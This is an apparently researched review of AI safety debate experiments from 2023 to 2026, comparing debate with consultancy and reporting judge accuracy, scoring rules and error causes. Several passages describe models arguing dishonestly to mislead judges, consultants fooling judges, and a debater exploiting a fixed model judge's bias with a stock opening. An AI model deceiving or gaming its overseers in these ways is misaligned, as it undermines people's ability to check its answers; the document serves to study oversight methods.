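Michael and colleagues tested free-text debate with 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The main experiment ran from February to August 2023.

The judge saw the story only through quotes. Before the debate, the judge gave a probability for each answer, and in 91% of debates these were between 45% and 55%. Each debater could then write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. After every round, the judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and could write a reply of up to 750 characters. Judges used these replies to ask questions, explain how they understood the story so far, or tell debaters what they still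 needed to prove.

The judge's score depended on p, the probability they finally gave to the correct answer, and t, the number of times they chose to continue:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who gives the correct answer 90% scores about −0.15, one who gives it 10% scores about −3.3, and one who gives it 1% scores about −6.6. As with the scoring rule that OpenAI's team used for its debaters, the best policy is to report what you believe. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. They had no penalty for extra rounds, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to end the debate sooner.

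The researchers settled on these rules after pilots that began in autumn 2022. They first tried debates in which the judge took no part and the debaters alternated until both agreed to stop. Debaters weren't sure whether they had dealt with a point, and could be drawn into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Debates often stopped too early because the honest debater, who knew the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who didn't.

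The pilots also shaped the turn order. Simultaneous openings stopped one debater from framing the question for both sides and made the dishonest debater invent a story without seeing the honest one. Later turns were sequential to make the argument easier to follow. Debaters didn't always use the extra space when the length limit was longer, and shorter limits sometimes left no room for a complete argument. Michael and colleagues describe trying only versions of free text, and they don't mention a pilot with separate claims, recursion or cross-examination.

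Judges in these debates did not have to follow the 2018 proposal's rule that they should vote against anyone caught lying. Human debaters misread stories, so an honest one can say something false by accident. Judges were told only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, but they still tended to rule strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help.

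This is some evidence for Bowman and Lanham's expectation that judges develop norms without formal rules. But besides winning and losing, the participants learned from seeing the correct answer after each debate and from regular sessions the researchers held to discuss what had gone wrong and how to improve.

### A debate about an arms sale

Michael and colleagues published several transcripts to illustrate their observations. In one, the question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater had to argue that Pashkov wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the dishonest debater that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

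In the opening round, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested over a cache of arms and claimed a Russian had framed them. The dishonest debater supported the wrong answer with a genuine quote from Pashkov, who said at the sale that his side favoured any disturbance close to the United States. The judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability, partly because they thought the honest debater hadn't mentioned any arms.

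The honest debater protested that the quote did mention them. The judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the correct answer, then asked the honest debater to show how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and pointed out that this happened after the scene the opponent kept quoting. The judge had also asked the dishonest debater for the whole scene, but it exceeded the quote limit. The judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

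A one-round debate would have ended in the wrong verdict here. The judge's questions also moved the discussion from general impressions to a single event, which is part of what recursion does in a structured debate. Unlike in a structured debate, the judge chose the event. In OpenAI's physics debates, the judge often didn't know enough to make such a choice.

In a consultancy on the same question, an expert argued for the wrong answer and the judge got the question wrong. The researchers picked this pair of transcripts because debate had succeeded where consultancy failed, so the pair shows how an opponent can help but not how often one does.

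### Accuracy, length and confidence

The study produced 413 sessions, some with people as debaters or consultants and some with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. The judges were always people. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

| Setting | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score | Calibration error |
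|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, which means that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. This leaves little margin for other factors that favoured debate, such as practice. The researchers added consultancy only in June, when the participants were already experienced at judging debates, and the participants were still learning how to handle consultants when the feedback sessions began.

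Even a perfect judge would probably not have scored 100%, because the debaters thought that some of the official answers were arguable or wrong. From the debaters' ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. Judges differed a lot in accuracy, and the best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them.

Debates were also shorter, at 68% of the length of consultancies, and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to keep producing quotes because the judge has no other reason to believe them, whereas a debater's claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it. Consultants defending wrong answers fooled the judge 40% of the time. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, they could say that the story contained none, because there was no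 opponent to quote it.

Judges' accuracy was nearly the same in debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people, and judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

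Michael and colleagues take the comparison between GPT-4 and people as evidence that greater skill makes debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. This is weak evidence for a trend because it covers only two levels of skill, and people differ from GPT-4 in other relevant ways. The researchers note that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at defending wrong answers.

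Under its instructions, GPT-4 had to organise its answer into claims, sub-claims and objections, and debaters could concede or challenge objections, much as in OpenAI's 2019 rules. But the GPT-4 debates don't test recursion, because no rule made a challenged objection the subject of the next round and the judge still ruled on the whole transcript.

The judges' scores are less encouraging than their accuracy. A judge who stopped immediately at 50–50 would have scored −1. Only human debate had a better average score, and only by 0.11. The penalty for extra rounds explains some of the low scores, and the rest comes from confident wrong answers, which lose many points under the scoring rule.

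Calibration error, the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, was lowest in human debates. In those debates, judges who were less than 90% sure tended to be right more often than they thought, but those who were more than 90% sure were overconfident. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Bowman said that the judge had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, even after months of practice and discussion, and that he saw no easy way to make the method much more robust.

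The plan to let debates end undecided protects judges who know that they haven't understood an argument, but these judges were sometimes nearly certain when they were wrong. They had also started with no opinion about the story, which is easier than starting with a mistaken belief.

### The mistakes judges made

Michael and colleagues reviewed the human sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several.

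| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Bad question or wrong official answer | 13% | 4% |
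| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 8% | 4% |
| Question depended on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| Correct answer was only implied in the story | 4% | 8% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

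The accuracy figures imply about 25 wrong verdicts in each column, so one session is worth about four percentage points.

Two of the more common causes of wrong verdicts in the 2023 debates resemble problems that OpenAI's team had with free text in 2019. Judges missed clear arguments in 38% of the wrong verdicts, much as the 2019 judges had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered. Lack of response from debaters contributed to 21% of the wrong verdicts, or about five debates, and is similar to the 2019 debaters' tendency to talk past each other.

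The second resemblance is only partial. In 2019 the dishonest debater avoided the honest debater's questions as a tactic, whereas the 2023 category covers honest debaters who failed to answer the dishonest side. Outright confusion was also rare in 2023. The researchers thought only one of the debates that judges got wrong would have been difficult for an attentive judge to follow.

Judges stopped too soon in a third of the debates they judged incorrectly, either after a single round or just after changing sides, so nobody could challenge the reasoning behind their final view. The penalty for continuing was meant to be small enough to avoid this. For a judge at 90% confidence, another round was worth the penalty if it would raise that confidence to 92%. The researchers suspect that they hadn't allowed for the effort of judging another round. They propose requiring at least one more round in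 both situations, which would add a rule to a format meant to have few rules.

Michael and colleagues are hopeful that better debaters would reduce the most common type of error, in which the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. But they also expect dishonest debaters to improve. The dishonest debaters in their experiment may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily, in which case the 84% accuracy partly reflects weak opposition.

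### Whether the results favour free text over structure

The gap between 84% and 74% measures the effect of adding an opponent. The debates and consultancies were both in free text, so the study did not test the effect of structure. Comparing the study with OpenAI's trials cannot isolate that effect either, because the two differ in too many other ways.

OpenAI's debaters argued about physics puzzles, whereas the NYU debaters could settle disputes with quotes from a story. Michael and colleagues cite these differences to explain why they saw little obfuscation, and add that OpenAI's debates had no interaction with the judge. That matches the structured rules, but in the later free-text trials that Barnes and colleagues describe, judges could talk to the debaters, and the debates still failed. Letting judges ask questions is therefore unlikely, by itself, to explain the better results in 2023.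 The type of question and the verified quotes are more likely explanations.

The two groups also had different standards for success, which explains some of the apparent disagreement over whether free text works. The NYU team wanted debate to beat consultancy, and it did. Debate's 84% accuracy would have missed OpenAI's 90% target, but that target would have been very hard to meet on these questions, where the estimated ceiling was 92.5%.

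Comparing these debates with the two earlier NYU studies doesn't isolate the effect of the format either. Michael and colleagues think their debates worked better because they could always continue for another round, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't skim the story and ignore the arguments. They changed all three at once, and say the accuracy figures aren't comparable.

The 2023 study also changed the baseline. Parrish and colleagues had asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides. The 2023 study had no condition in which judges saw only the quotes, so it doesn't show whether, or how much, the prose around them helped. Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters combined, but their judges still did worse, which suggests that judges benefit when both sides choose the quotes.

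Michael and colleagues recommend free text, with a verdict on the whole transcript, for future experiments in training models to debate. This is a reasonable working choice, since people could use the format and judges did fairly well with it. But they didn't design the study to compare free text with separate claims or recursion, so their results don't show that it is better.

A story may also be the kind of subject where recursion helps least, since these judges needed fewer than three rounds on average and saw only a small part of the text. Michael and colleagues warn that some expert knowledge, such as an intuition built up from thousands of cases, may not be reducible to a few quotes. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, who had worked on the study, also cites its restriction to one domain as a caveat.

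Bowman's group had already begun preparing a harder test, GPQA, a set of questions written by people with doctoral-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Scientists from other fields find the questions difficult even with half an hour and a search engine. In December 2023, Bowman said that language models weren't yet good enough to debate them.

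## Model debaters and model judges, 2023–2024: free text with checked quotes

From 2023, researchers ran free-text debates between language models instead of people, usually with a model as the judge too. The debaters still argued in ordinary prose, mostly about a hidden passage, and the judge ruled on the whole transcript. Using models let researchers run far more debates than people could write, compare debaters of different skill, and train debaters to win, which was the purpose of the 2018 proposal. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results describe debate among the models of 2023 and 2024.

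### How software checks a model's quotes

Language models can misquote a story or invent lines, so researchers had software check their quotes. As in Anthropic's experiments, debaters put tags around each quote, software compared it with the story and marked it verified or unverified, and researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues' software ignored punctuation and capitalization when matching quotes, and it didn't check words outside the tags. The debaters saw the labels in later rounds.

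Khan and colleagues also told debaters that repeating a quote gave no advantage, and that they should point out when an opponent hadn't quoted the story. Model judges didn't always follow their instructions, and sometimes believed unverified quotes.

The check can also hurt the honest side. One transcript in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is about a story in which Blote wants a time machine, but Dan takes him in a flying carrier to a prison, where people "do time". The honest debater quoted the lines in which the carrier passes through a barred door, but the software marked them as unverified. The dishonest debater argued that the destination was a time machine factory and had three verified quotes, including one in which Blote thinks he has arrived at an assembly area. A judge who followed the instructions strictly would have ignored the most important lines in the debate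 and trusted three misleading ones.

When Kenton and colleagues asked models for a "quote", the models often copied only what characters in the text had said, and found nothing to quote in articles without characters. Asking for a "passage" instead solved the problem.

### From one unseen statement to three rounds

Anthropic had tried debates over several rounds before 2023, but the models failed to engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for that long. The team hoped the models could still write good opening statements, so in its 2023 experiments each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's and tried to answer the most obvious objections in advance.

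The team first wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, were good enough for debate research. It expected to need several rounds of debate eventually, perhaps with the judge taking part, as proposed in the agenda it was working from.

One model, based on Claude 2, wrote the statements for both answers. The judge, another version of Claude 2, scored each answer. The reward for a statement was its own answer's score minus the other answer's score, so the two rewards summed to zero. On some questions, the team also trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the two statements. The team used 1,586 questions for training and tested the judge on 500 others. For comparison, it trained a judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

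| Training steps | Judge with both statements | Judge with the question only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Judges who read the statements were 5.9 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't before the judges were trained, and 10.7 points more accurate afterward. Each figure averages over debaters at different stages of training, so the rise in accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge. The team found no strong relationship between debater skill and judge accuracy. It also didn't compare debate with consultancy, so these results don't show whether having two sides helped.

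Training the judge alongside the debater also eliminated a problem from earlier runs with a fixed judge. In those runs, the debater had learned to begin its case for a wrong answer by saying that the correct answer might look right at first glance. The judge favored arguments that began this way, whatever followed.

By February 2024, Khan and colleagues had had models debate for three rounds. They considered this the minimum for a real exchange, since a debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. In each round, both debaters read the previous rounds, then wrote at the same time.

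Several of the rules were meant to counter biases in model judges. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse, so Khan and colleagues asked for about 100 words and rejected anything outside 70 to 150. Some judges also favoured whichever answer came first or second, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

To make the debaters more persuasive without training them, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling. The debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which couldn't see the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater, the results were:

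| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Whole story | 92.5% | 89%, from earlier research |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people on 47 questions. The 60% baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, because a judge who had seen a debate about a story would already know something about it. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, both when they only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could also ask questions (p = 0.048).

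The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for the model judge is harder to interpret. Consultants are assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would be right half the time. Researchers at NYU later pointed out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge had agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Its 54% accuracy therefore reflects a general tendency to agree as well as the lack of an opponent. Human judges agreed less readily, and their gap was ten points, the same as in the 2023 study with human debaters.

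Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2018 proposal had a stricter protocol, in which checking one small part could settle the whole debate. They argue that their results show judging full transcripts is already useful. They did not test the stricter protocol.

### Whether persuasive debaters make judges more accurate

Training a model to win debates makes it more persuasive. Khan and colleagues designed much of their study to test whether more persuasive debaters also make the truth easier for the judge to identify, since persuasiveness helps the judge only if they do.

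They held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different ways of selecting or revising arguments. They rated them with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, and GPT-3.5 with the same sampling had −60. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates.

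Researchers can calculate these ratings without knowing the correct answers, so they could also use them on questions that nobody can answer. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and that this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. When two copies of the same model debated new questions, judges were more accurate if the model had a higher rating.

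By contrast, selecting consultants' most persuasive arguments helped them more when they were defending the wrong answer, so judges became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned during their original training to argue well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at deception.

To check the result for debates with human judges, the researchers tested two weaker debaters, and accuracy fell. It fell by about the same amount for both, although their ratings were 79 and −60. People and models apparently find different things persuasive, so a rating based on model judges may be a poor guide to how a debater would affect people.

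In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested a wider set of tasks and found a weaker relationship between debater strength and judge accuracy. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate when an article was hidden from them, but the pattern was less clear on other tasks. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating but didn't significantly improve judge accuracy. They called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because selecting persuasive arguments is meant to approximate the effect of training.

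In September 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU reported a direct test in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. They then had it debate copies of itself over two rounds and trained it on speeches the judge had scored.

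To score the speeches, Arnesen and colleagues picked one side at random and had it write two versions of its first speech. Each version led to a separate second round, in which the same side again wrote two versions, giving four complete debates. A second speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that side's answer, and a first speech's score was the average of that confidence over the two debates that contained it. Training made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring speech in each pair, and adjusted it more when the scores differed more.

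The researchers trained the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from two earlier studies. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though the consultants had not yet been trained to persuade it. The researchers wanted a judge that started from even odds, so that consultancy would be a tougher baseline for debate.

Over the second stage of training, the debater's expected win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 held-out questions, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), although the debater's reward depended only on the judge's confidence, not on the correct answer. Consultants also learned to convince the judge more often, but the judge became no more accurate.

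The two kinds of training affected the models' arguments differently. The debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words after the second stage. The consultant quoted 70% less, a barely significant change, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's new habits were also effective with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The win rates that GPT-4o and the training judge gave to different versions of the debater had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant.

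The rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that training debaters to win can reward behaviour that helps the judge, at least at this level of skill. Much of that behaviour may have been quoting more of the story. Khan and colleagues had already found that, without training, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotes.

### Questions without a hidden passage

Khan and colleagues concede that their strong and weak models differed only in what they had read, a limitation that Kenton and colleagues later tried to overcome. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had tested debate on questions where the debaters had no extra information. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten question sets than the best simple method of asking GPT-4 directly. Claude 2 judged no better after reading debates between GPT-4 debaters, although GPT-4 was the stronger model.

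Researchers chose a hidden-passage task partly because of these failures. They also chose it because models often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer to a factual or mathematical question, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. When one debater concedes, the judge can easily pick the right answer, so the round doesn't test whether debate works. With a long story, a debater can usually find quotes that make the wrong answer look plausible. The favourable results from hidden passages therefore come from a task that researchers picked partly because debate worked on it.

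Kenton and colleagues tested nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model responses. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The last task used questions with images that they could all see. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest Google model in the study, and four models served as judges.

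Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. The comparison with a judge who answers alone was less favourable:

| Judge | With a hidden article | With the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same as the debaters | debate better | debate worse |

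Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only judge that could read images, and debate made no significant difference on questions with images (p = 0.11). On questions based on an article, judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Debate helped these two only slightly or not at all when judges and debaters had the same information, which was less than the researchers had hoped. They suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates, and suggest training judges for the task.

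They also reviewed 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Half were about short logic puzzles, and in 11 of these 12 the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge didn't use it. The other half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by reading them in a way that suited its answer. OpenAI's team had a similar problem with the meaning of "displacement", but the debaters in this study had no way to make an opponent commit to one reading in advance. Kenton and colleagues list debate with cross-examination as possible future work.

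### Assigned and chosen answers

Kenton and colleagues also asked what would happen if a model could argue for the answer it believed, since this is closer to how developers would use debate in training. The risk is that training could reward a persuasive model for its own mistakes.

They reused the existing debates to study what happens when a model chooses which answer to defend. They asked the debater model each question directly, then treated whichever side had defended the model's own answer as if it had chosen that answer freely. They did the same for consultancy. The results therefore show how judges responded to a model arguing for its own answer, but not whether models argue differently when they know they have a choice.

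The model's own answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. A judge who always agreed with the model would have had the same accuracy. Judges in consultancy tended to agree with the consultant, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Judges in debate were somewhat less accurate than those in consultancy when the model was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

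Which format looks better depends on what the researcher measures. On questions with a hidden article, consultancy had higher overall accuracy because the model was usually right, so judges who agreed with it usually were too. But if developers reward a model every time a judge agrees with it, they also reinforce its errors. For training, catching the 12% of answers that are wrong may matter more than avoiding occasional doubts about right ones. Kenton and colleagues also suggest letting each debater choose which answer to defend, so that both can defend the same one.

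### Whether more rounds or the judge's questions helped

If debate works because debaters expose each other's errors, judges should be more accurate after the debaters have had a chance to reply. Three groups tested this with model judges, and none found a benefit from later rounds.

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy then stayed high, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 became less accurate as the transcript grew. The researchers suspect that the honest debater kept failing to find the best quotes while the dishonest one became more persuasive. In consultancy, judges' accuracy improved with more rounds, perhaps because asking questions made the judge less inclined to agree. Kenton and colleagues compared one round with three and found no significant difference in either debate or consultancy.

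Arnesen and colleagues trained a separate model for one-round debates, in which debaters cannot reply to each other. Judges were as accurate with these debates as with two-round ones, even though they had less to read.

One of their published transcripts suggests why replies added so little. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling together. The first argues that the family wants to colonise planets, and quotes a character's plan to have many children and build a community. The second argues that the motive is money, and quotes the grandfather's complaint that his relatives are waiting to inherit his fortune. In the next round, each debater says that the other has misinterpreted the character's words, but a judge who can't read the story has little basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

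Kenton and colleagues also compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones and found no significant difference in accuracy. This doesn't rule out an advantage for the last speaker, which would help the honest debater in about half the debates and the dishonest debater in the other half, so the effects could cancel out on average.

Khan and colleagues compared static debate, in which the judge reads a finished transcript, with interactive debate, in which the judge can write to the debaters after each round to ask for clarification or direct them to a particular issue. Human judges were equally accurate in both. Model judges did slightly worse in interactive debate, with GPT-4-Turbo asking the questions, than in static debate. Khan and colleagues found the human result surprising, since questions let judges direct a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about. Kenton and colleagues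 left interactive debate out of their study because of that result.

The result also differs from the 2023 NYU study of human debaters, where judges' questions cleared up basic misunderstandings and led debaters to decisive quotes. The two results are compatible because the debaters in the two studies weren't equally good at using what the judge told them. A judge's request for evidence helps only if the debater can find it, and the honest models' main weakness was choosing poor quotes.

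People may also make more use of later rounds than models do. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. All the experiments that varied the number of rounds used model judges, so they don't show whether people would do as well with a single round.

### Separating the evidence from the argument

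In a debate about a passage the judge cannot see, the debaters reveal parts of the text and explain what they mean. Khan and colleagues separated the effects of the quotes and the explanations by running three versions, in which the debaters could use only quotes, only prose, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was the debater and the judge.

In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and prose, and least accurate with prose alone. The dishonest side could make any claim about the story when it argued only in prose, but with only quotes it had to find real lines that pointed to the wrong answer and couldn't argue against the lines that didn't. Khan and colleagues kept the prose because it makes a debate easier for people to read and is closer to how people use language models.

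So with a model judge, their free-text format was less accurate than the same format without the free text. In the one-turn study at NYU in 2022, human judges had also done slightly better with excerpts alone than with excerpts and arguments. Khan and colleagues didn't repeat their test with people, but 81% of the judges in their survey said they mostly relied on quotes. When people judged a debate wrongly, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor choice of quotes, which contributed to 67% of the errors. A failure to answer the opponent contributed to 26%.

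Arnesen and colleagues made a different separation, between hearing both sides and letting them reply to each other. They compared debate with three kinds of consultancy and averaged the judge's accuracy over all stages of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | a case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | a case for each answer, separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
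| Double consultancy | both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and by seven when the two sides couldn't see each other's arguments. Of those seven points, four came from considering a case for each answer and three from reading the cases side by side.

Replies may not explain the last two points either. The models in double consultancy had learned to persuade a judge without an opponent, while those in debate had learned to beat one. In one-round debates, where the judge reads two independent cases in both formats, the models trained for debate still led to more accurate verdicts in the second half of training. An opponent may therefore help mainly during training, because a model that makes unsupported claims loses to one that quotes the story. Arnesen and colleagues found little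 evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

These findings come from debaters that were poor at refutation and questions that a few good quotes could settle. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a task gives debaters little reason to expose flaws in an opponent's argument, though doing so is central to the case for debate. Their tasks without a hidden article come closer to testing argument alone, because the debaters have no private evidence to reveal. On those tasks, debate hardly improved on the judge's own answers. But the errors on the logic puzzles show that the judge sometimes had good refutations available and couldn't use them. A better judge, or a format that directed the judge to the disputed step, might have produced a different result.

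The researchers disagree about how much relying on a checking tool limits the value of their results. Khan and colleagues say that without one, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. They expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that the judge can trust, such as published sources, experimental data or the output of a simulator. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people supervising a much more capable system would have such a tool for the claims that matter. Khan and colleagues partly agree, because a stronger model may have learned things in training that it can't cite and that no tool can easily verify.

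## Tests that change or remove one part of the format, 2025–2026

No published study appears to have tested the model judges of 2024 on the same questions in both structured and free-text form, which is needed to find out whether a structured format would have helped them. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 change smaller parts of free-text debate, such as whether a critic takes part, whether the debaters may reply, and what the judge initially believes.

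Two studies come close to comparing structured and free-text formats directly. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses debates stored as graphs, with links showing which argument supports or attacks which. The researchers removed the links and gave language models the arguments as plain dialogue, in order of appearance. This tests how well models follow an unstructured debate, but not whether the links would have helped them.

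*Debate as Reward* (2026) structures the judging. Several copies of one model jointly decide whether two research ideas match. Analyst copies split the ideas into methodological components, and an evaluator gives the verdict. With two analysts and one evaluator, every match the group accepted was genuine, but it found only 30% of the genuine matches. Without an analyst, only 78% of the accepted matches were genuine. Splitting up the question made the accepted matches more reliable, but no one in this experiment argued for a wrong answer. The problems in OpenAI's trials began when a dishonest debater split up the question.

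### Adding a critic to a single answer

Elasky and colleagues came closest to changing one part of a debate at a time. In their experiment, a proposer model solves a problem, and a weaker model sees the problem and judges whether the solution is right. The researchers kept the solution the same and varied what else the judge read:

- Answer only: the solution, with no argument for it.
- Consultancy: the solution and two speeches in which the proposer defends it.
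- Critic's opening: the solution and a critic's verdict on it.
- Full debate: the solution, the critic's verdict, and two rounds of speeches from both sides.

The proposer defends its own solution and the critic may agree with it, so neither has to argue for something it thinks is false. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline than assigned consultancy. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid.

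Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the plain average of one F1 score for right solutions and another for wrong solutions. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For right solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The F1 for wrong solutions is calculated the same way. If 74 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 74%, but its F1 is 0.85 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

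The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from consultancy to full debate. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone: debater, judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99%, 98% |
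| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (p = 0.23) | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (p = 0.93) | 67%, 53% |

Macro-F1 can overstate debate's benefit because it gives higher scores to judges who answer "right" and "wrong" about equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by answering "right" half the time, but 0.40 by answering "right" 90% of the time. Consultancy makes judges agree more often, so this effect alone could account for part of a gain. But in the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often without rejecting many more right ones, which requires telling right solutions from wrong ones.

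The two null results leave room for a small effect, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about three to five points.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge treats the critic's verdict as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise.

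Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the weaker Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. The debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including those where debate had no effect, so that advantage doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded.

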